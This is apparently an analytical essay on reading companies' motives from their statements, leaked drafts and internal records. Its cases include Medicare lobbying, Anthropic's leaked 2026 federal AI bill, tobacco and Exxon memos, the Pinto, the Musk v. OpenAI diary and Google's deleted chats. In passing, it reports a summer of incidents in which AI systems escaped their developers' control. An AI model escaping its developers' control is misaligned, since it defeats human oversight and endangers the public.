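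The figure of 0.05 won't suit every company. A manufacturer in 1964 had little to gain from praising Medicare, but an AI developer with a reputation for caution might gain a good deal from praising a strict bill that it knows will fail, since it gets the credit without having to comply. If such a company would endorse a hopeless bill half the time even when it didn't want the bill to pass, the likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 1.2.

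### Swenson's rebuttal and the 2019 exchange

Swenson replied in *Misrepresented Interests* (2018) that Broockman had dismissed genuine support as camouflage. He thought the NAM was unrepresentative of American business. Thirty-seven state manufacturers' associations had signed a joint statement asking Congress for particular changes to the Medicare bill, without objecting to its purpose, design or financing. He also pointed to General Motors. Byrnes had recalled in an interview that big companies, or perhaps GM in particular, thought they might do better under Medicare in the long run. GM fit Swenson's theory because it already provided generous benefits that some competitors didn't. Many business leaders had also backed Johnson in 1964.

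Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, found that an Illinois association behind the joint statement had told Congress in January 1964, before the election, that Medicare was "socialistic legislation" and that it opposed the programme in any form. Its mild tone in the later statement therefore looks like a response to defeat. Swenson also thought it meaningful that twenty-two state chambers of commerce were absent from the opposition, but Broockman searched state newspapers and the *Congressional Record* and found no sign that any of them had supported Medicare. Inferring business's views from its support for Johnson is also unreliable, because unions supported him too, and the same reasoning would show that business and labour agreed about everything.

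The evidence about GM is harder to assess. Byrnes's words were "Maybe we might come out better", and Swenson left out the "maybe". Broockman suggested that GM could have played down Medicare so that Byrnes would concentrate on a labour bill that worried GM more. That is possible, but Broockman offers no evidence for it. His better point is that a vague recollection from one congressman can't establish what GM wanted.

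Broockman has the stronger case on the business associations, because he can show what they said before and after their prospects changed. There is little evidence about individual large companies, and a few may well have wanted Medicare, or at least not minded it.

Both men's rules are useful, and either can lead an analyst into circular reasoning. Broockman's is to compare a group's stated position with what it said in other circumstances before trusting it. But an analyst who is sure business opposes a programme can find a strategic reason for any friendly remark, as Broockman did with GM. To avoid this, she should decide in advance what would count as sincere support. Reasonable signs would be supporting a bill with little chance of passing, or continuing to support it after its chances had collapsed. She should also consider whether the company really changed its mind, which is more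 plausible if its costs or competitors changed at the same time as the politics.

Swenson's rule is to work out what a company stood to gain, and to believe its statements of support when they fit that interest. But an analyst who believes a statement for that reason can't then cite it as separate proof that the company acted on that interest. The twenty-two chambers that said nothing were about as likely to stay silent if they were quietly opposed as if they were quietly in favour, so it is especially tempting to read their silence as whatever fits their assumed interest.

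### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

Analysts rarely get to compare what an AI developer says in public with what it proposes to legislators in private. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the largest developers and their models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal court for an order to block the model, and no other agency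 or official could suspend one. The bill would preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Anthropic had taken public positions on most of these subjects. In June 2026 it published its Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the framework as a plan that starts with transparency and extends to government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

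| Subject | Earlier public position | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial ties to the developer; a system to rate and assign them | Evaluators certify themselves, and the developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Dangerous models | Government can block or delay their release | Commerce must persuade a court that the risk is imminent and very large |
| Changing the rules | Regulators should be able to update them | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
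| State laws | Preempt them only in return for a very strong federal standard | Preempts several kinds of state AI safety law |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The framework also had developers hiring their own evaluators, so the change is that the draft lacks a system of ratings and assignments. Letting the government ask a court to block a model is one way of giving it the power to block that model. But the draft is clearly weaker than the framework on evaluators, and it contradicts what Anthropic said about updating rules.

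Critics compared Anthropic's draft mainly with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier version of their bill would have preempted state laws for three years. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, noted that the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators and requires them to have a licence. The two bills preempt much the same state laws, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's bill, the court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. The bill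 doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim also thought parts of Anthropic's draft were better, including its rules on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on the automation of AI research.

### The critics' reading and the company's explanation

Hashim thinks the draft is the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. The administration had given Anthropic reason to do so. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, believes Anthropic is more worried that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone.

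Anthropic has given three explanations of its draft AI safety bill. One came on the day of the leak, when a spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and called them sensible policies that Congress should act on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, gave a longer account. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. The damage thresholds came from California's existing rules. He promised to rewrite the language on preemption, and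 pointed out that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also restrict regulation. He said the bar for blocking models must not be so high that the government could never use the power, but he defended having a court apply a real standard, because officials could abuse that power.

In December Amodei went further in a reply to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders say sensible things about AI legislation but that people should now judge the company by its actions. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, Amodei said he had never read the draft, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He contrasted it with SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024,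 for which he had personally written several alternative versions and telephoned the governor. He also said that his team had exceeded its task by producing what looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Amodei's description of the draft as a rough exercise that misstated Anthropic's proposals is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's earlier statement that it represented them. By Broockman's rule, the spokesperson's statement deserves more weight, because the company had much more reason to disown the draft after the backlash than before it. Amodei may well be telling the truth about not having read the draft, which would make it poor evidence of what he personally wanted. It is still evidence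 about Anthropic, because the company's lobbyists gave it to Congress and its spokesperson stood by it.

### What the draft says about Anthropic's motives

Anthropic wrote the confidential draft for congressional offices, whose support any federal law would need. That makes the draft a bargaining position, even if nobody else was supposed to see it, so we can't assume that it states the company's true preference and that the public framework is advertising. An internal memo about which clauses the company would give up would be much better evidence of what it wants.

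If Anthropic wanted a strict law and weakened the draft to win votes, that would explain the preemption clause fairly well, given what Cimino said about reluctant members. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state laws more than a single federal one, so the resulting law normally includes some preemption. The weak rules on evaluators are harder to explain this way. A Republican and a Democrat had already sponsored a bill that licensed evaluators, and someone who wants a strict law would not normally open negotiations by asking for less than that bill did. Anthropic may have doubted that the FRONTIER Act could pass, but it hasn't given this as its reason.

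A company that wanted to head off stricter rules would offer a limited alternative once strong rules began to look likely, as the business groups did over Medicare. Hashim says strong rules had begun to look likely by October, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. The draft's preemption clause and its lack of any power to update the rules both fit this motive. But by Amodei's account, Anthropic had spent the previous year pushing for laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than SB 53, and had helped to pass a strong one in Illinois. A company trying to keep regulation weak would be unlikely to do that. It might do so to frighten other developers into accepting a federal law, though that would take a lot of effort for a weak law.

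The draft is evidence against two other suspicions. After Amodei's post, people on social media repeated Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules that would shut out open-source competitors. If that were the motive, we would expect rules that are expensive to meet and a regulator with wide discretion. The draft instead has evaluators certify themselves and compete on price, which would keep costs low for everyone, and it gives Commerce very little discretion. The draft also gives little support to the idea that Anthropic was trying to escape lawsuits. Cimino says it preserves state common law on liability, and a company that badly wanted a liability shield could have asked for one in a confidential draft. But Anthropic may have left one out because Democrats would have refused, so this evidence makes the motive less likely without ruling it out. OpenAI's change of position on a liability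 shield in Illinois raises the same difficulty.

One position recurs in different circumstances. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to amend SB 1047 by "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", in a letter quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. The state would hold companies responsible for disasters that happened instead of deciding beforehand what they must do to prevent them. Amodei says he wrote most of that letter. The 2026 draft leaves liability in place and makes it hard to stop a model in advance. After the leak, Cimino gave way on preemption but kept defending a demanding test in court, even though conceding that too would have pleased the critics. Anthropic probably wants firm limits on the government's power to stop a model before it does harm.

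Confidence in that judgement should be low to moderate, because the 2024 letter was part of a negotiation. The June framework also called for a power to block models but did not describe the limits in the same terms.

Even if the judgement is right, we can't tell from the text why Anthropic wants those limits. The company might be protecting its revenue, or it might sincerely fear that a hostile administration would use safety powers to punish developers it dislikes. Since Anthropic was the developer in dispute with the Pentagon, either motive would lead its lawyers to ask for a court order and to bar other officials from acting alone. The one-sided list of harms for the court to consider fits the commercial motive somewhat better, because a drafter worried only about abuse would have no reason to leave out the danger to the public. The omission might also be a drafting mistake, and the lawyers'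 earlier versions and emails could show whether it was.

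## What internal documents can and cannot prove

Lawyers' drafts and executives' emails sometimes reach the public, mostly through lawsuits and leaks. As evidence of motive, they have an advantage over public statements because people writing to colleagues have less reason to impress legislators or customers. But people also write to influence their colleagues. A manager may write a memo to win a bigger budget, or to have something on file if a project fails.

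### How historians read a company document

Kipping, Wadhwani and Bucheli (2014), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Historical Sources*, describe how researchers can use old documents to study organisations. Researchers first look for a source's biases and judge how far to trust it on the question at hand (*source criticism*). They then compare it with other sources (*triangulation*) and interpret it in its original context.

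Suppose a researcher obtains an email in which someone at an AI developer wrote, "If we publish this report, people will sue us." The email is weak evidence of the company's motives if the writer was an engineer with no say over publication, but much stronger if the company's top lawyer sent it to the chief executive the day before the company postponed the report. If the lawyer sent it a month after the postponement, it can't have influenced the decision, though it may describe what people had been thinking. The researcher would look for other sources, such as meeting minutes or an earlier schedule, to find out whether the chief executive acted on the lawyer's warning.

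Utrecht University's *History Research Guide* tells students to ask about an author's motives and possible hidden agenda. This is sensible, but can lead a researcher who studies motives into another circular argument. If she already thinks a company is dishonest, she may believe its damaging memos and dismiss its innocent ones as written for show. It is safer to decide how far to trust a document based on the circumstances in which it was written, before considering which theory it supports.

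Company archives also have gaps. The business historian Stephanie Decker argued in *The Silence of the Archives* (2013) that historians should ask who had the power to create and keep a company's records, since people without that power left few traces in them. Decisions made outside formal meetings may also go unrecorded, such as when two founders settle something over breakfast.

### The tobacco industry's plan to create doubt

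In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to help pay for research into smoking and health. To an outsider, the promise could have been a sincere effort to learn the truth or a way to delay the answer.

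The industry's own papers, which came out decades later through leaks and lawsuits, make the second explanation far more likely. In 1969 someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a proposal that "doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, wrote to its president that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

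Panzer's memo is better evidence than the more famous 1969 paper. The paper was a proposal, so it shows what one employee wanted to do, and the company might have rejected it. Panzer was a senior official privately describing an existing policy to his boss. He was complaining that the policy was no longer enough, so he had little reason to invent it. His account matches how the companies behaved in public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, concluded after a long trial that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

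Panzer wrote that the strategy defended the industry in lawsuits, politics and public opinion. His memo is therefore excellent evidence that the industry created doubt deliberately, but weak evidence that fear of lawsuits was the decisive reason. The companies might have done the same to keep customers even if nobody could have sued them.

### What Exxon's scientists knew

*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares all the known projections of global warming that the oil company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate. On average the scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04, which was about what academic and government scientists expected. In public, however, the company stressed how uncertain climate science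 was, and its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed such projections as the product of unproven models.

The accuracy of Exxon's climate projections is limited evidence of motive. Nobody at the company in 1985 could check a forecast against the temperatures of 2015, so a forecast's later accuracy doesn't prove that executives believed it. The projections' agreement with those of outside scientists at the time is better evidence, because it gave executives a reason to take them seriously. Exxon's scientists had also been briefing senior management about the greenhouse effect since 1977.

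The hypothesis of deliberate concealment passes a hoop test on this evidence, but the evidence doesn't identify a motive. Executives who knew the science might have questioned it to protect oil sales or to avoid expensive regulation, and Raymond may sincerely have distrusted all climate models, including his own staff's.

A 1988 memo is more informative. In it, an Exxon public affairs manager drafted a company position that included emphasising the uncertainty of the science. Unlike any temperature projection, this is good evidence that the emphasis was deliberate. But a company could adopt the same position for any of the reasons above, so even this memo supports a weaker conclusion than Panzer's. Similarly, if an AI developer found a dangerous ability in its own model and then opposed a safety bill, the test results would show what it knew at the time, but it might have opposed the bill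 for some other reason.

### The Ford Pinto memo

The Pinto was a small Ford whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published an article, "Pinto Madness", that featured a cost-benefit analysis by Ford. The analysis put the benefits of a safety improvement at $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, as well as injuries and burnt vehicles. The improvement would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137 million in all. Many readers concluded that Ford had calculated it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fix the car.

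The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford's staff wrote the analysis in 1973 for the federal safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It covered cars and light trucks across the American industry and did not consider rear-end collisions. The $200,000 figure came from the regulator. The Pinto had already been on sale for three years, so the analysis could not have influenced its original design.

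Asking when Ford wrote the memo and for whom would have revealed the problem. But the correction doesn't clear Ford. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a lawsuit over a 1972 Pinto fire, the plaintiffs produced a 1971 internal report that recommended waiting until 1976 to fit extra protection around the fuel tanks of Ford's cars, including the Pinto, to save $20.9 million. Few people have heard of this report, but it is much better evidence than the famous memo, because it covers the Pinto's fuel tank, Ford's staff wrote it before the accident, and it gives cost as the reason for waiting.

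The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued in 1999 that Ford never made a single decision to sell a car it knew to be unusually dangerous. Different departments each handled part of the problem by ordinary industry standards, much as Vaughan found at NASA. The 1971 report is consistent with this view, since it shows that cost was a reason for delaying an improvement, but not that managers thought the Pinto was more dangerous than other small cars.

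### What OpenAI's founders wrote in 2017

The 2026 trial of *Musk v. OpenAI* made some of OpenAI's private papers public. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million. He left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which eventually raised billions of dollars from Microsoft. In August 2024 Musk sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit while secretly planning to turn it into a business.

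The main evidence dates from late 2017, when the founders had realised they would need far more money than donors were likely to give. Brockman kept private notes at the time, which Musk's lawyers call a diary. The table's extracts come from the court ruling that sent the case to trial, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A "b-corp" is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

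| Date in 2017 | Writer and reader | Extract |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Musk to the other founders | "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" |
| 21 September | Altman to Musk | "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" |
| September | Brockman, for himself | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" |
| 6 November | Brockman, for himself | "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" |
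| 6 November | Brockman, for himself | "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" |
| Some days later | Brockman, for himself | "it would be nice to be making the billions" |

Brockman had also told Musk, through an OpenAI adviser who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with the nonprofit. After the November remark about commitment, he added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told Bloomberg (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026) that there was substantial evidence that the founders had given "knowingly false assurances" to enrich themselves.

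OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Straight after the sentence about a lie, Brockman wrote that the "statement must be, right now we have these concerns" and that they wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI says that Musk was demanding that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and that they refused because they might not be able to keep their word. The extra sentence makes OpenAI's reading the more natural one, because a man planning to lie would have little need to work out an honest statement.

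Another passage from the same day is harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman imagined turning OpenAI into a for-profit and wrote of Musk that "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting to do so. Brockman was predicting Musk's response to a change that had not happened, but "correctly" suggests he thought they were hiding how much they wanted a for-profit. OpenAI says that Musk and his staff knew they wanted one.

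The September assurances came before the November notes, so Brockman may have meant what he said and later changed his mind. But he kept telling Musk until January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Someone can promise to try while hoping for something else, and the founders were trying to raise donations that winter. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman testified at the trial that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He had a strong motive to say so in 2026, but his private remark that they could not say they were committed supports him.

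### Three possible motives in one diary

Brockman's notes are good evidence of his own thinking, because he wrote them at the time and apparently expected no one else to read them. They are much weaker evidence about Altman. "We" often means only Brockman and Sutskever, and in the November notes Brockman recorded Altman saying that he held his views weakly and mainly wanted the other two to be happy. Sutskever also said he had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in a nonprofit. Brockman mixed his own thoughts with what other people told him, so a careless reader could attribute Musk's opinions to Brockman.

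The notes support at least three reasons for wanting a for-profit company. Brockman wanted to be rich. He and the others doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money, and expected to need $10 billion eventually. They also wanted to be free of Musk, who by OpenAI's account was demanding full control. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote on 6 November.

Musk's lawyers concentrated on the first reason. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that one of them questioned Brockman about the $1 billion entry after he had disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. The entry is evidence that money mattered to him, since many people in his position would not have written it. The size of the stake adds almost no evidence, because the stake would be worth the same today even if he had wanted the for-profit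 only to pay for computers.

The date of the entry affects its meaning. Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, reported that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which makes the assurance look false. The judge dated it only to September. In the same entry, Brockman called this their only chance to "get out from Elon" and complained that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "the economics". Those remarks would make sense if he was still negotiating over a for-profit that Musk wanted to control. The full, dated page might show which account is right.

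Other people's records give each side some support. In March 2018, after Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. Scott had no part in the founders' quarrel, so his surprise is useful evidence of how the plan looked to an outsider, but he didn't know what Musk had been told. That August, Altman sent Musk a draft of the terms for the for-profit subsidiary, which would be surprising if he was determined to keep it secret. Musk didn't reply. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the cap on investors' profits, or had told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit.

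Brockman very likely hoped to get rich from a for-profit OpenAI, and he was likely not fully frank with Musk about how much he wanted one. It is much less certain whether he would have wanted one without the prospect of wealth, because the need for capital and the wish to escape Musk might each have been reason enough.

### Why the verdict left the motive undecided

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to decide the case without a trial. It argued, among other things, that the founders had made no misrepresentation that Musk could sue over, that he had not justifiably relied on what they said, and that he had sued too late. She refused in January 2026, writing that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. Toberoff treated this as confirmation. But at that stage a judge has to interpret the evidence as favourably as possible to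 the side opposing the request, so she decided only that a jury might reasonably agree with Musk.

After three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was the first question on the verdict form, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), and the jurors never reached the allegations themselves.

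Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that, to rule on the merits of Musk's claims, the court would have had to decide whether the founders' dealings with him had created a charitable trust and whether the founders had broken it. Even that ruling might not have settled their motive, since people can break a trust for many reasons. A ruling about deadlines concerns what Musk knew, or should have known, and when. The jury's answer counts slightly against the idea that the founders hid everything from him, though they may have tried to and failed.

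Musk replied that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question was when. He treated their gains as proof of their intentions. OpenAI made a similar argument about him. *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026) reports that OpenAI said he was motivated by revenge and had sued only after failing to win control. OpenAI also said that he wanted to help his own AI company, xAI. A lawsuit that might cripple a competitor was certainly in Musk's interest, but he would have had the same interest if he sincerely believed that the founders had cheated him. The jury did not consider his motives either.

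### How lawyers choose what the public sees

Nearly everything outsiders know about these documents comes from people trying to win a legal case. A lawyer reads thousands of pages and puts forward the few that help her client, so the extracts may be accurate and still give a false impression.

Musk's filing described him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes that OpenAI published, Musk said they needed to move from a nonprofit to something that was essentially a philanthropic endeavour "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The omitted words change the meaning by showing that Musk was also discussing a for-profit. The judge's order quoted "philanthropic endeavor" without those words too. Brockman had written that saying he was committed would be a lie if they were setting up a b-corp three months later, but the judge quoted "a lie"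 and left out that condition.

OpenAI's extracts are also selective. It left out the part of the November notes that comes right after the passage about not being honest with Musk, and in its commentary it quoted some of the lines most helpful to it without the surrounding text. A reader will learn more from comparing the two sides' versions than from either one alone, because each side has a reason to print what the other omitted.

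Even an extract in full context can mislead if it came from a large enough search. Suppose an executive with an innocent motive writes something that looks damaging on one page in a thousand, while a guilty one does so on five pages in a thousand. A damaging remark on a page picked at random would then have a likelihood ratio of 5. But lawyers read everything and report what they find:

| Pages searched | Chance of at least one damaging remark if guilty | Chance if innocent | Ratio |
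|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | Almost 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

These invented figures assume that the pages are independent. After lawyers have searched 3,000 pages, finding something damaging is almost useless as evidence, because they would probably have found something anyway. The number of damaging remarks would be more informative, and so would a remark that innocent people hardly ever make. Panzer's description of a twenty-year strategy remains strong evidence even though it came from an archive of millions of pages, because an industry without such a strategy would be very unlikely to produce a memo like that.

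Lawyers also affect what people write in the first place. In Epic Games' lawsuit against Google over its app store, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described "troubling evidence" that Google's employees, including its chief executive, had improperly claimed legal privilege to keep communications secret. It also found that employees widely understood that they should discuss sensitive subjects in ways that left no record.

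### Google's deleted chats

Google employees could turn off a chat's "history", and the company would then delete the messages after 24 hours. The Justice Department, which was suing Google for monopolising internet search, complained that this went on until 8 February 2023. By then the case was more than two years old, and Google had a legal duty to keep relevant evidence.

American courts can respond to such losses with an *adverse inference*, a conclusion that the missing records would have hurt the party that lost them. For electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, lets a court draw this inference, or tell a jury that it may or must do so, only if the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. Before this version of the rule took effect in 2015, at least four federal appeals courts had held that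 carelessness could be enough, according to *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. The committee that drafted the change reasoned that carelessly lost records might just as easily have helped the party that lost them.

In the Epic case, Judge James Donato concluded that Google had intended to keep the chats out of court, according to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*. He told the jury that it "may infer" that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google, according to The Blaze's *Never seen anything so egregious*. Legal Dive cited a newspaper report that he had told jurors to "assume" this, which would have been a much stronger instruction. Donato deliberately chose the weaker, permissive instruction, which he called "reasonable and proportionate" in a passage quoted in Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*.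 The jury found for Epic on every count, but nobody outside the jury room knows how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

In the search case, the Justice Department proposed in its closing slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2024), that the court presume Google had intended to maintain its monopoly. That August, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally, but he declined to sanction it for the deletions, saying that sanctions would not have changed his view of its liability.

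### Using the rule outside a courtroom

An adverse inference is partly a penalty. If companies could destroy evidence without consequence, more of them would, so courts have a reason to presume the worst even when they are unsure what the messages contained. A researcher isn't trying to punish anyone, so she should instead ask how likely the company would have been to lose these particular records under each explanation.

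Suppose she thinks there is a 0.30 probability that an AI developer postponed a safety report because it feared lawsuits. These are invented figures for what she might learn about its messages:

| What happened to the messages | Probability if it feared lawsuits | Probability if it did not | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company refused to show them to a journalist | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
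| Its software deleted all staff messages after 24 hours, as it had for years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Executives used disappearing messages only when discussing the report | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Executives deleted them after a court had ordered the company to keep them | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

Almost every company withholds its internal messages from journalists, and a routine deletion policy destroys helpful and harmful messages alike. Selective deletion is more suspicious, but it still leaves considerable doubt because executives might have been hiding something else, such as plans for a rival product or rude remarks about a customer. Even if a court finds that a company deleted messages to deprive an opponent of evidence, the company's motive for deleting them may differ from its motive for the decision discussed in them.

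The Justice Department also asked the court to stop Google from arguing that "the absence of evidence is evidence of its absence". Researchers can adopt this part of the request more safely. If a company has deleted the messages in which an incriminating remark would have appeared, failing to find one should neither lower nor raise the probability of the suspected motive. The Iraq analysts made the mistake of raising it.

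## What costly actions and comparisons between companies reveal

Even a company that deletes its messages can't easily hide which contracts it turns down, which rules it asks for or whom it lets into its offices. Jervis explained in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) why some conduct is better evidence than words. A *signal*, such as a diplomatic note, is a statement or action that gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and audience, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An *index* is behaviour that observers believe is linked to a government's real intentions or abilities, so a dishonest government would struggle to fake it.

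An AI developer's promise to take safety seriously is a signal, while the share of its computing power it uses for safety research is closer to an index. But Jervis warned that people can manipulate an index once they know that others are watching it. For example, a developer that knows journalists count its safety staff could relabel other teams as safety teams.

### When a cost is informative

A signal is more believable when it is costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can *sink costs* by bearing them at the start, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can *tie its hands*, so that it bears the costs later if it doesn't follow through, as when a president makes a public threat that voters would punish him for abandoning. An AI developer sinks costs when it builds a safety laboratory. It ties its hands when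 it publishes a promise, but only to the extent that someone is willing to punish it for breaking the promise.

Either kind of action is informative about a motive if it is worth taking for a company with that motive but not for one without it. Suppose an outside audit costs $20 million and earns any company that commissions one $8 million in goodwill. A company that wants to find dangerous flaws also values the auditors' findings at $15 million, so it comes out $3 million ahead. A company that wants only the goodwill would lose $12 million, so it doesn't commission an audit. Now suppose a large customer offers a contract worth $25 million in profit to any developer with an audit. Both companies will commission one, and the audit no longer helps an observer tell them apart, even though it still costs $20 million.

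Costly signals persuade people. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolute the politicians thought a leader was. The experiment did not test whether people are right to believe such signals.

### Raising rivals' costs

Some costs are investments. In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided it hurts competitors more. Competitors with higher costs charge more or sell less, which lets the firm raise its own price. If the firm sells the same amount as before, it gains whenever the market price rises by more than its own average cost. For example, a rule that adds $1 to its cost per unit and $3 to the price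 earns it another $2 per unit. In the American coal industry, large mechanised mines could gain from an industry-wide wage rise because it raised costs more for small mines, which needed more workers per ton.

A company that asks for a strict rule is not necessarily making a sacrifice, so an analyst has to compare how much the rule would add to its costs and to its competitors' costs. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. The law would therefore have added little to Anthropic's costs, which makes the endorsement weak evidence of concern for safety. But the law would also have done little to hurt large competitors that were already complying.

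Anthropic added that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. Like the employers who already paid for pensions, it could want the same rule for its competitors whether or not it cared about the precautions themselves.

### Three developers and the Massachusetts bill

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and have an interest in avoiding expensive regulation. In 2026 they disagreed about a proposed amendment to a Massachusetts economic development bill. Under the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), large developers would publish a report on catastrophic risks and update it at least every 180 days. They would also hire outsiders to evaluate those risks at least every 120 days and to audit their compliance every year. The evaluators would get access to the most capable models and publish their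 own findings.

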